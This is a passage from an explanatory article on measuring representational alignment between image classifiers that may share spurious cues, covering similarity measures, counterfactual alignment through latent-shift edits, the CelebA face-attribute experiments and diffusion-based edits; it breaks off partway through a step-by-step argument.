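# Measuring representational alignment between classifiers that share spurious features

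## What it means for two classifiers to be aligned

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, given the same inputs, arrange them internally in the same way. Neuroscientists measure it between artificial networks and brains, and machine-learning researchers measure it between one network and another. The survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, lists some of the purposes: following how a network changes during training, checking what a small network has taken over from a large one that it imitates, choosing networks for an ensemble. (AI safety researchers also call a system aligned when it does what people intend. That is a different subject.)

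Suppose we train a classifier to sort photographs into "cow" and "no cow", using ordinary photographs in which cows stand on grass and hardly ever on a beach. The classifier may learn what a cow looks like, but it may also learn to associate green hills with "cow" and sand with "no cow", a rule that works nearly as well on photographs like the training ones. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed this problem in a commercial image-tagging service of the time. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for cows on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

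Suppose someone else has built a second cow classifier, and a similarity measure gives the pair a score close to its maximum. Whether this is a good result depends on what the measure compared, and on whether the features the two classifiers share come from the cow or from the grass.

### Layers, representations and features

A neural-network classifier is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and returns another list. The first takes an image's pixel values, the last returns a score for every class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The list that an intermediate layer returns is the image's representation at that layer.

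A layer's responses to a set of photographs form a matrix with one row per photograph and one column per neuron, so 1,000 photographs and 512 neurons give a 1,000 by 512 matrix. Researchers comparing two classifiers use the same photographs in the same order, so row 17 belongs to the same picture in both matrices. But neuron 5 of one network has no special relation to neuron 5 of the other, and the networks may not even have the same number of neurons. Most measures therefore ignore the order of the columns, and many ignore rotations too. The matrices cover only the photographs used, so if none shows a cow on a beach, no score computed from them can reflect how the classifiers respond to one.

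A feature is a property of the input, such as the outline of an animal or the colour of the ground. An intended feature, such as the shape of a cow, belongs to what the label names. A spurious feature, such as the pasture behind the cow, predicts the label in the data without being part of what the label names. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls such a feature "correlated" until a classifier picks it up, and "harmful" once the feature alone triggers the prediction, with no object of the class in the picture. The wider usage calls a feature spurious whether or not any classifier has picked it up, which is useful because it leaves open what a given classifier does with the feature.

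Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "shortcut learning" for when a model learns rules that do well on standard tests but fail under changed conditions. Their toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions varied. At least three rules solve the original task (shape, position, and the number of white pixels), and test images drawn from the same source as the training images cannot distinguish between them.

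Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two classifiers work alike. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) examined 42 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some had the same accuracy on clean images but very different accuracy when noise covered everything except the intended features.

### Encoding a feature and using it

A classifier encodes a feature if the feature can be recovered from its representation. The usual test is to train a probe, a small and often linear classifier, to predict the feature from the representation. A classifier uses a feature if changing that feature alone changes its output. For example, if the score for "cow" drops when the same cow is shown on sand instead of grass, the classifier uses the background.

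Two classifiers can have similar representations but make different predictions, and the reverse is also possible. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained a network on a version in which every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land, then tested it on all four combinations of bird and background. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 38.4%. When the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, against 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. So the first network had learned to recognise the birds nearly as well as the second, but the scenery had outweighed the birds in its predictions. In a second set of experiments, which used pairs of small pictures stacked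 one above the other, some networks scored 0% on the worst combination, although a probe could still recover the intended feature from their last convolutional layer with high accuracy.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found the opposite mismatch as well. They trained a vision transformer, a network that keeps a separate vector for each patch of the image, to count black shapes, and transplanted one shape's vector between images with different counts. In the middle layers, the transplant changed the network's answer, although a probe could barely read the count from that vector. In the final layers, a probe read the count with over 90% accuracy, but the transplant did not change the answer. This is one network on a toy task, but the pattern held over 20 pairs of images.

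Something similar happens in text. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truth and falsehood from a language model's activations. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked them twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Deleting features that appeared in both rankings flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%.

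Probes can also succeed by detecting something correlated with their target instead of the target itself, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. For example, a probe trained to detect "cow shape" on photographs in which every cow stands on grass may detect grass instead. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this by training their probes on data in which all combinations of features were equally common.

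The choice of layer matters too. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) reports that shallow layers contribute mostly to encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly to losing the intended one. Comparing classifiers at one layer may therefore miss what a comparison at another would detect.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who reports that two classifiers are aligned may be claiming any of the following:

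1. Their outputs are the same.
2. Their representations have the same geometry, so that photographs which lie close together in one lie close together in the other.
3. Their parts are interchangeable, so that the early layers of one can feed the later layers of the other.
4. They use the same input features.

The established vocabulary doesn't distinguish these meanings. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues uses "functional similarity" to mean similar outputs, while *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses it to mean interchangeability. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) calls two classifiers aligned when an edit that lowers the output of one also lowers the output of the other, and takes this as a sign of shared feature use.

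Two networks can produce the same outputs from hidden representations with different geometry. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show this for a network with two linear layers, ŷ = W₂W₁x, where x is the input, W₁x is the hidden representation and ŷ is the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because the two Qs cancel. But the hidden representation becomes QW₁x, which generally changes the distances between inputs unless Q is a rotation or reflection. This leaves so much freedom that Braun and colleagues could choose a solution whose hidden points form the outline of an elephant. There is much less freedom if the network must also tolerate noise in its weights, so trained networks may resemble each other more than identical outputs alone would require.

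Two classifiers with the same representational geometry can also produce different outputs. If W₁ stays fixed and W₂ changes, the representation stays the same but the function changes. For example, two cow classifiers could share every layer except the last, where one gives weight to the animal and the other to the grass. Almudévar and Ortega prove that two representations with exactly the same information about the input are interchangeable for any task that depends on the input alone. But their theorem concerns what an ideal last layer could extract and doesn't establish what the actual last layers do.

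### When outputs agree and features differ

Two classifiers can give the same outputs on their training data while using different features. Suppose the data contain only red triangles, labelled 1, and blue circles, labelled 0. One classifier could return 1 for any triangle and another could return 1 for anything red.

| Image | In the training data | Shape classifier | Colour classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
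| Red triangle | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Blue triangle | no | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle | no | 0 | 1 |

On images like the training ones, both classifiers are always right, so they always agree. If a share *p* of the test images keeps the training pairing of shape and colour, the two agree on exactly that share. Changing only the test set therefore moves their agreement from 100% at *p* = 1 to 50% on an even mix of all four shape-colour combinations and 0% at *p* = 0.

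If each classifier has a single hidden neuron that holds its answer, the two representation matrices for red triangles and blue circles are the same column of ones and zeros. Their geometry matches perfectly, and either classifier's last layer works on the other's hidden neuron. Three of the four claims hold without exception, yet the classifiers share no input feature, so painting a red triangle blue changes only one classifier's output.

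Trained networks rarely divide the features so neatly. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on data where shape and colour predicted the label equally well. Colour could be decoded nearly perfectly from the trained networks, and shape considerably less well. Decodability doesn't establish which feature the networks used to classify, but the result suggests that two networks trained separately on such data are more likely to rely on the same feature than on different ones.

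### Measuring alignment, and why the shared cue matters

Alignment measures fall into three families. Geometric measures, such as representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the pattern of distances or similarities between inputs in one network with the pattern in another. Stitching measures join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and record how well the combined network classifies. Response-to-edit measures alter an image to change one classifier's output, then record how much the other's output changes.

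Of these three, only the last tests feature use at all directly. A high score from either of the others does not necessarily mean that the classifiers use the same features. For example, *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that networks can be stitched together even when they represent very different information.

The mistake matters in practice because classifiers that share a spurious feature fail together when it disappears. Suppose a farm uses two cow classifiers to check each other, and each misses 20% of the cows. If the misses are independent, both classifiers miss the same cow 4% of the time. If both miss exactly the cows on sand, they miss the same cow 20% of the time, and the second classifier makes the farm more confident without catching any cows the first one missed.

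Real classifiers share failures of this kind. Neuhaus and colleagues identified 322 spurious features across 233 ImageNet classes, then searched the web for pictures that contained the spurious feature but not the class object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of bird feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". These pictures were chosen to demonstrate the effect, so they show that the classifiers share the flaw but not how often it causes errors.

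Beery and colleagues tested a classifier on wildlife camera pictures and found an error rate of 19.06% at sites from the training data and 41.04% at new sites in the same region, with the same species. Cropping the pictures to the animal cut these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The rate was still higher at new sites, so the scenery around the animal can't fully explain the difference. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports a similar effect in sound classifiers. When tested on recordings without the spurious background sound they had been trained with, classifiers recognised fewer examples of every target class than classifiers trained on clean recordings did.

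Language models make the same mistakes more often than expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one collection of test results and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second, at least about double the baseline. More accurate models had more correlated errors. The cause need not be a spurious feature, since questions with one tempting wrong option would produce the same figures. Whatever the cause, agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

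### Spurious for what purpose

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the machine-learning literature and found that very few papers relied on causal definitions. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not carry over to new data, because a human would not have used it, or because relying on it could do harm.

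These objections can lead to different conclusions. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal token X-ray technicians place in the corner of the image. All four objections apply to it, but they call for different remedies. The height of the tide correlates with the brightness of the night only because the moon drives both, but it still works as a predictor. *Core Risk Minimization* gives an intermediate case, in which a flame can hide a matchstick almost completely but is also good evidence that a matchstick is there.

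Even with a formal definition, someone must judge which features are spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and an attribute that is not predictive of that label, but applying this definition requires first deciding which attributes those are. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

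A similarity score is computed only from activations and outputs, so it does not take into account what the classifiers are for. In *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) accept that there is no general ground truth for such scores. For one of their tests, they add artificial shortcuts to the training data so that they know in advance which networks had reason to rely on them.

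Two networks that both respond to the water in the Waterbirds pictures get the same alignment score whether they are used to count ducks or map wetlands. The water is a spurious feature for counting ducks, but for mapping wetlands it is the intended feature and the bird is spurious. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the case where the background is the label and got similar results.

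## Comparing classifiers through counterfactual images

If we suspect that a cow classifier relies on grass, we can paint sand over the grass in a photograph and see whether the "cow" score drops. But this tests only features we already suspect. Counterfactual alignment, which Cohen and colleagues first posted in December 2023, instead uses one of the classifiers to determine the edit. The experimenter changes the photograph in whatever way lowers this base classifier's output, runs other, downstream classifiers on the resulting counterfactual image, and records how much their outputs change.

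### Making the edit

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, developed the editing technique, latent shift, for chest X-rays. It requires an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder E that compresses an image x into a shorter list of numbers z (the latent code) and a decoder D that turns such a list back into an image. None of the classifiers plays a part in training the autoencoder, so the same one can serve for all of them. The procedure for one photograph is:

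1. Encode the photograph, z = E(x), and decode the result. The reconstruction D(z) looks much like x but is not identical to it.
2. Run the base classifier f_b on the reconstruction and compute the gradient of its output with respect to z. The gradient lists, for each number in z, how fast the output rises as that number increases.
3. Move the latent code against the gradient: z_λ = z − λ · ∂f_b(D(z))/∂z, where λ is the size of the step.
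4. Decode z_λ and run the base classifier on the new image. Keep enlarging the step until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise.
5. Run the downstream classifiers on the final image, D(z_λ).

Outputs range from 0 to 1, so a fall of 0.6 usually turns a confident "yes" into a "no". Because step 2 happens only once, all the codes in step 4 lie on one straight line.

We change the image through the decoder to prevent adversarial examples. If we changed the pixels directly along the gradient, we would probably get a picture that looks the same to a person but receives a different prediction. Using the decoder limits the search to pictures it can produce. How well this works depends on the length of the latent code. In the X-ray study, edits targeting the "enlarged heart" output produced scattered spots when the code was long. With a shorter code, the heart visibly changed size, and with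 a very short one, the ribs disappeared from the reconstruction.

### Relative change

Cohen and colleagues summarise the result for each downstream classifier f₁ in one number:

relative change = [f₁(D(z_λ)) − f₁(D(z))] / [f_b(D(z_λ)) − f_b(D(z))]

The numerator is the downstream classifier's change in output and the denominator is the base classifier's. Some invented outputs show how to read it:

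| Classifier | Before the edit | After the edit | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Downstream A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Downstream B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Downstream C | 0.20 | 0.80 | −1 |

A's output falls by the same amount as the base classifier's, B's does not change, and C's rises by that amount, which is inverse alignment.

"Before the edit" refers to the reconstruction, not the original photograph. In the X-ray study, Cohen and colleagues found that reconstruction alone lowered the classifiers' outputs by an average of 0.12 on images with the disease and 0.04 on images without it. Suppose reconstruction lowers the outputs of the base classifier and a second classifier by 0.12 each, and the edit then lowers only the base output, by a further 0.60. The second classifier ignored the edit, so its relative change is 0 when measured from the reconstruction,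 but it would be 0.12/0.72, or about 0.17, if we measured from the original photograph.

Correlation is more familiar than relative change, but it ignores the size of the change. It measures only how closely the points follow a line when we plot the downstream output against the base output for every step of the search. If the base output goes from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 while the downstream output goes from 0.500 to 0.498, 0.496 and 0.494, the correlation is 1, although the downstream output barely changes. The relative change is 0.006/0.6, or 0.01. Cohen and colleagues report that correlation gave them false positives of this kind.

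*Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) uses a measure close to the numerator alone. The experimenter runs a detector for one known spurious feature on a medical image before and after the edit, and a large change in the detector's output indicates that the disease classifier relied on that feature. Relative change generalises this by using any classifier as the detector. However, a downstream classifier responds to whatever features it uses, which may not be the one it is named after, and this mismatch is the source of false negative alignment.

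### Forty face attributes

The main experiment used CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes such as "smiling", "male" and "wearing lipstick". Cohen and colleagues took existing classifiers for all 40 attributes and an existing face autoencoder. For each classifier, they edited 400 photographs and averaged the relative change of every other classifier. This gives a 40-by-40 matrix, with base classifiers in the rows and downstream classifiers in the columns.

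The "male" classifier makes little use of the correlation between "male" and "big nose", which appears both in CelebA's labels and in the classifiers' outputs on unedited photographs. When an edit lowered the "male" output, the "big nose" output fell only 0.19 times as far on average. The edits for "male" mostly changed hair and makeup, and on average the "wearing lipstick" and "no beard" outputs rose 0.69 and 0.55 times as far as the "male" output fell. The correlation therefore comes mostly from the celebrities in the dataset, and comparing outputs on unedited photographs would overstate how much the two classifiers share features.

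The labels "pointy nose" and "smiling" are hardly correlated, yet edits that lower the "pointy nose" output also lower the "smiling" output. The labels give little reason to check this pair, which is a good argument for computing the whole matrix. The method can also distinguish classifiers that rely on the same part of the face. Saliency maps highlight the nose for both "pointy nose" and "big nose", but an edit that lowers one output tends to raise the other.

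An average near zero can, however, result from large changes that cancel out. If the relative change is 0.6 on half the photographs and −0.6 on the other half, the average is 0, the same as for a classifier that never responds. Spurious features often matter only in a few unusual photographs, and for those the individual values are more useful than the matrix. Cohen and colleagues use the matrix to decide which pairs to examine and then go through individual images.

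### A planted eyebrow cue

To check that the method detects a spurious feature when there is one, Cohen and colleagues built a classifier with a known flaw:

f_biased(x) = f_smiling(x) + 0.3 · f_arched_eyebrows(x)

With the ordinary "smiling" classifier as the base, the relative change of "arched eyebrows" was 0.01, and the edit left the eyebrows unchanged. With the biased classifier as the base, the relative change was 0.97, and the edit visibly flattened the eyebrows.

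The planted cue had a weight of 0.3, so the relative change of 0.97 does not measure the strength of the bias. If an edit lowers the biased output by 0.60, a relative change of 0.97 means that the "arched eyebrows" output fell by about 0.58. With a weight of 0.3, that explains about 0.17 of the fall in the biased output, and the smile explains the other 0.43. The eyebrows therefore account for 29% of the change.

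A little calculus shows what else the number depends on. Let g_b and g₁ be the gradients of the base and downstream outputs with respect to the latent code. A small step λ against g_b lowers the base output by about λ(g_b · g_b) and the downstream output by about λ(g₁ · g_b), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Dividing one by the other gives

relative change ≈ (g₁ · g_b) / (g_b · g_b)

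For the biased classifier, g_b is the smile gradient plus 0.3 times the eyebrow gradient. The value of 0.01 for the unbiased classifier suggests that these two gradients are nearly perpendicular. If they are exactly perpendicular, the relative change is 0.3k/(1 + 0.09k), where k is the squared length of the eyebrow gradient divided by that of the smile gradient. If both outputs are equally sensitive to the latent code, k is 1 and the relative change is 0.28. To reach 0.97, k must be about 4.6, which would make the eyebrow output roughly twice as sensitive as the smile output. For very large k, the relative change approaches 3.3. This is only a sketch because the real edits are not small steps, but it shows that the same planted weight can produce very different scores, depending on how easily the decoder can change eyebrows.

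The test is also fairly easy. Cohen and colleagues added the cue to the output, whereas a real classifier would learn it in training and might mix it with other features. The downstream classifiers also included one for the planted cue. In the version published in 2025, Cohen and colleagues also applied the method to classifiers trained with GroupDRO, JTT and FLAC, three techniques for reducing reliance on spurious features.

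### Values above 1 and pairs that disagree

Correlation is the same in both directions and never exceeds 1. Relative change has neither property, as a smaller matrix in the appendix shows. Cohen and colleagues computed it for 13 attributes on photographs that they had held out for testing. Some of its entries are:

| Pair (A, B) | A as base, B downstream | B as base, A downstream |
|---|---|---|
| wearing lipstick, heavy makeup | 1.26 | 0.39 |
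| attractive, heavy makeup | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| smiling, high cheekbones | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| big nose, bushy eyebrows | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| pointy nose, smiling | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| pointy nose, big nose | −0.86 | −0.42 |

The 1.26 means that when an edit lowered the "wearing lipstick" output, the "heavy makeup" output fell even further. It describes sensitivity, so a value above 1 doesn't mean the two classifiers are more than perfectly aligned.

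Some asymmetry follows from the approximate formula. Swapping the base and downstream classifiers leaves the numerator g₁ · g_b the same but changes the denominator from g_b · g_b to g₁ · g₁. Values therefore tend to be high when a classifier with a steep output is downstream and low when that classifier is the base. For lipstick and makeup, values of 1.26 and 0.39 would fit a makeup output about 1.8 times as steep as the lipstick output.

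But the formula can't explain a pair such as "big nose" and "bushy eyebrows", where one value is positive and the other slightly negative, because the small-step approximation always gives both directions the same sign on a single photograph. The difference must come from the length of the steps or from the photographs themselves. Each row of the matrix uses photographs that its own base classifier labeled "yes", and an edit may work differently on people with big noses than on people with bushy eyebrows.

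The choice of photographs seems to matter a lot. In the 40 by 40 matrix from the first version of the paper, "smiling" and "high cheekbones" have a relative change of 0.63 in both directions. In the held-out matrix, the same pair has 0.90 and 0.04. "Male" and "wearing lipstick", which Cohen and colleagues present as an example of asymmetry, have −0.39 and −0.41 in that matrix. So it would be unwise to draw conclusions from one pair's asymmetry without recomputing it on other photographs.

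Small denominators make this worse. The search stops when the base output starts to rise, even if it has fallen by only 0.02. If a downstream output then falls by 0.03, the relative change is 1.5, and if it rises by 0.03, the relative change is −1.5. If the base output had fallen by 0.60, the same fluctuations would give 0.05 and −0.05. Cohen and colleagues had this problem when they tried to remove biases by adding classifiers together. As the base changes shrank, the relative changes became erratic and the procedure failed to converge. They solved it by keeping only photographs on which the base output fell by more than 0.6. The diagonal of the matrix doesn't reveal the problem, because a base classifier compared with itself always scores 1, however little its output fell.

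### Features that the decoder cannot draw

Everything so far assumes that the autoencoder can change the features the classifiers use. Suppose that two cow classifiers both rely on a tiny watermark in the corner of the photograph, and that the autoencoder blurs small text. The reconstruction has no legible watermark, and changing the latent code can't restore or remove it. The relative change will reflect only the features that the autoencoder preserves, so two classifiers with the same serious flaw may score 0.

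In the X-ray study, classifier output dropped after reconstruction, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that the autoencoder had removed features that contributed to a high prediction. They had also tuned the autoencoder to draw particular diseases and did not expect it to draw others equally well. Comparing the classifiers' outputs on originals and reconstructions takes little compute, and a large difference means that the edits leave part of the classifiers' behaviour untested.

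A decoder can also change several features at once. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz et al., 2026) gives the example of a blond-hair classifier trained on faces in which blond hair correlates with being female and wearing makeup. An edit that follows the classifier's overall direction changes hair colour, makeup and apparent gender together. If the output of a "male" classifier then rises, the "blond" classifier may have used gender as a cue, or the generator may have produced the combination of features most common in its training data. The edit does not isolate any one feature, so it cannot show which of them the classifier uses. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes more generally that it can be hard to tell whether an edited image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's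 tendencies or accidents of the optimisation.

Doing without a generator is no solution. Cohen and colleagues tried an older method, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, on the smiling classifier with the planted eyebrow cue. It looks for an image x′ that minimises

λ · d(x, x′) + (f(x′) − y′)²

where y′ is the output we want and d is the distance between the two images, pixel by pixel (λ is here a weight and not a step size). The method did change the prediction, but it did so by covering the face with small swirls. The "arched eyebrows" output stayed where it was. Anyone relying on these images would have concluded that the classifier was free of a bias that its builders had put there themselves.

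### One network with forty last layers

The 40 face classifiers are outputs of a single network and differ only in their last layer, where each applies its own weights to the same representation of a photograph. At any shared layer, "pointy nose" and "big nose" therefore have the same representation matrix, and RSA, CKA or any other geometric measure would give every pair a perfect score. Stitching would also work perfectly, because joining the shared layers to another classifier's last layer just gives that other classifier. Yet the relative changes in the held-out matrix range from −0.86 to 1.26.

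This is probably the clearest demonstration in a trained network that similar geometry does not imply shared feature use. By construction, all 40 classifiers encode the same features and differ only in which ones they use. Comparing hidden layers alone could not have revealed the planted eyebrow cue, because planting it didn't change those layers.

The shared layers also limit what the CelebA study can establish. An edit might move many of the outputs at once by exploiting an oddity in those layers that means nothing to a human viewer. In practice, people also mostly want to compare separately trained classifiers. The X-ray study used three of these with one autoencoder and found, for example, that one relied mostly on one side of the heart to detect enlargement while another relied on both. But it made separate edits for each classifier and compared the resulting images, so it didn't measure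 how edits made for one classifier affect another.

### Edits from diffusion models and separately trained classifiers

Most newer counterfactual methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. These models can produce a wider range of images than a simple autoencoder. Several studies have tested whether a diffusion edit that changes one network's prediction also changes another's.

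In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) made counterfactual images for a classifier and tested them on a copy, a new network trained from a different random start to reproduce the classifier's outputs. If an edit changes a feature that the classifier uses, it should usually flip the copy's decision as well. For a classifier of smiling faces, between 78% and 98% of the successful edits did so, depending on which of four methods generated them. Bender and colleagues then added a small mark like a copyright tag to the corner of the photographs, so that it correlated with smiling, and trained a classifier on these. Only 12% of the edits from one method, DiME, flipped the copy's decision, compared with 100% of those from their own method, SCE.

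Both methods were tested on the same classifier and the same copy, so the difference between 12% and 100% comes from the edits. DiME would have shown very little alignment between these two networks, even though one was trained to imitate the other. SCE may have had an advantage in this test, because it follows the gradient of another, smoothed copy of the classifier and could favour changes that such copies are generally sensitive to. Even so, a low score between separately trained classifiers is ambiguous until we know that the edits carry over to a copy of the base classifier.

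Edits to text have the same problem. *iFlip* (2026) used a language model to rewrite texts so that a classifier would change their label. When rewrites made for a classifier based on the language model BERT were tested on one based on its close relative RoBERTa, methods that stop at the first successful flip did substantially worse than when they worked on RoBERTa directly. A text that has only just crossed one classifier's boundary may not have crossed another's. Relative change is less affected by this, since it measures how far an output moves and doesn't require the downstream label to flip.

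A high score can also mislead. Bender and colleagues (2026) warn that an edit may transfer between networks and still mean nothing to a person, as some adversarial patterns fool many networks at once. They suspect this of SCE, which achieved high transfer rates by often painting masks and textures onto faces. So when two classifiers respond alike to an edit, a person still has to look at the image to check that the edit is meaningful.

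The generator may also make meaningful changes that do not come from the base classifier. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested this with a random classifier, which should have led to no substantive changes, but the edits still switched the class of almost 20% of the images. One possible cause is a helper network. The gradients of ordinary classifiers are noisy, so some diffusion methods combine them with the gradient of a second classifier that resists adversarial examples, and the resulting edit depends on both (*Back to the Feature*, 2025). Edits for two different base classifiers may therefore resemble each other because they share this helper. A random base classifier would make a sensible control for any alignment study, since any meaningful change it produces is due to the generator.

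A successful edit also doesn't mean that the base classifier has learned anything sensible. *CounterFlow* (2026) generated counterfactuals for a classifier of small photographs, then for the same network with a step of its input processing removed. Removing the step reduced the network's accuracy to 86.3%. The method changed the prediction on 100% of the images in both cases, and the edited images were about equally realistic.

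In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) instead searched for images on which two classifiers disagree. They adjusted the inputs of a diffusion model to maximise p_f(y) − p_g(y), the difference between the probabilities that classifiers f and g give to a class y. Comparing an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, they generated pictures of waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron" and spoons on wooden tables that it labelled "wooden spoon". They then found real photographs with the same effect, so these errors were not products of the generator. In another comparison, they generated empty wine glasses that one classifier labelled "goblet" and the other "red wine". Optimising for disagreement will nearly always produce some, so the images show how two classifiers differ but not how often. For finding a cue that only one classifier uses, though, this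 method is more direct than waiting for a low relative change.

Bender and colleagues (2026) try to solve the problem of edits that change several things at once. They start from a dictionary of directions in the representation of a large pretrained image model, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable feature. A diffusion model generates the image that results from moving the original along only one direction. The edit counts as a verified flip if the real classifier changes its decision on the new image and the intended feature has changed in the intended direction. Ranking the directions by verified flips gives a list of what the classifier responds to.

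Bender and colleagues had arranged the training data for a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats so that jets of water would be a shortcut. The water jet ranked first, with 92 verified flips. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" had 309 flips when calculated from the representation alone, the second most of any direction, but only 4 remained when the real classifier was run on the generated images. For a classifier of freight cars and passenger cars trained on unaltered data, the ranking included graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported as a spurious feature for freight cars, and railway tracks, which nobody had reported. The isolation is still imperfect, since the edits for "tracks" often redrew the whole scene, sometimes without any car in it.

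The dictionary does not depend on the classifier, so one could rank the same directions for two classifiers of the same label and see which appear on both lists. Bender and colleagues ranked directions for four classifiers, but each classifier had a different task.

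## How shared, crossed and opposed cues change the score

Nobody has a complete list of the features a trained network uses, so it is hard to tell whether a relative change of 0.75 between two networks is correct. With invented classifiers, we can choose the features and then compute the score. Let c be 1 if a photograph contains a cow and 0 if it doesn't, and let s be 1 if the background is a beach and 0 if it is grass. The photograph we edit shows a cow on grass, so c = 1 and s = 0. The word in quotation marks is the label the developer trained the classifier to predict.

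| Pair | Base classifier | Downstream classifier | Edit | Base output | Downstream output | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cow | "cow": 0.1 + 0.8c | "cow": 0.2 + 0.6c | remove the cow | 0.9 → 0.1 | 0.8 → 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Shared beach | "cow": 0.9 − 0.8s | "chicken": 0.7 − 0.6s | add a beach | 0.9 → 0.1 | 0.7 → 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Crossed | "cow": 0.9 − 0.8s | "beach": 0.1 + 0.8c | add a beach | 0.9 → 0.1 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0 |
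| Opposed | "cow": 0.9 − 0.8s | "beach": 0.1 + 0.8s | add a beach | 0.9 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.9 | −1 |

In the last three rows, the edit made for a "cow" classifier keeps the cow but puts it on sand. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) treats the edit's dependence on the classifier as a weakness. Its method ignores the classifier, learns what distinguishes two sets of medical images, and swaps only that. This makes sense for showing what a disease looks like, but to find out what a classifier uses, we need the edit to reflect how the classifier behaves, including its mistakes.

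The shared-cow and shared-beach pairs have the same score because their formulas differ only in the cue and a constant. If g = 1 − s stands for grass, the "cow" classifier in the shared-beach pair is 0.1 + 0.8g and the "chicken" classifier is 0.1 + 0.6g. These are the shared-cow formulas with grass in place of the cow, except for a constant that cancels when we subtract one output from another. So no measure based on changes in output can tell the two pairs apart. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues informally define a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and the formulas don't include that judgment.

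### Is a shared beach a false positive?

Cohen and colleagues call the shared-beach case spurious alignment. Their example is cow and chicken classifiers that both rely on beaches. They argue that the result isn't false, because the classifiers are aligned in the features they use.

Both classifiers respond to the beach, so the score is correct as a measure of shared features. But the conclusions people usually want to draw from a high score are false here, for example that both classifiers recognise farm animals, or that one can serve as a check on the other. Shown an empty pasture, the classifiers return 0.9 for "cow" and 0.7 for "chicken", and shown a beach with a cow and a chicken on it, they return 0.1 each. Whether the score is a false positive therefore depends on which claim we use it to support. The term "spurious alignment" is a little misleading, since only the cue is spurious.

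### From a classifier's name to its feature

Suppose someone concludes from the score of 0.75 that the "cow" classifier has learned something about chickens, perhaps feathers or a farmyard. The reasoning might go like this:

1. The edit lowered both the "cow" output and the "chicken" output.
2. The edit changed only features that the "cow" classifier uses.
3. So the two classifiers share a feature.
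4. The "chicken" classifier learned from photographs labelled for chickens, and it labels similar photographs correctly.
5. So the "chicken" classifier responds to chickens and to nothing else.
6. So the shared feature has to do with chickens.

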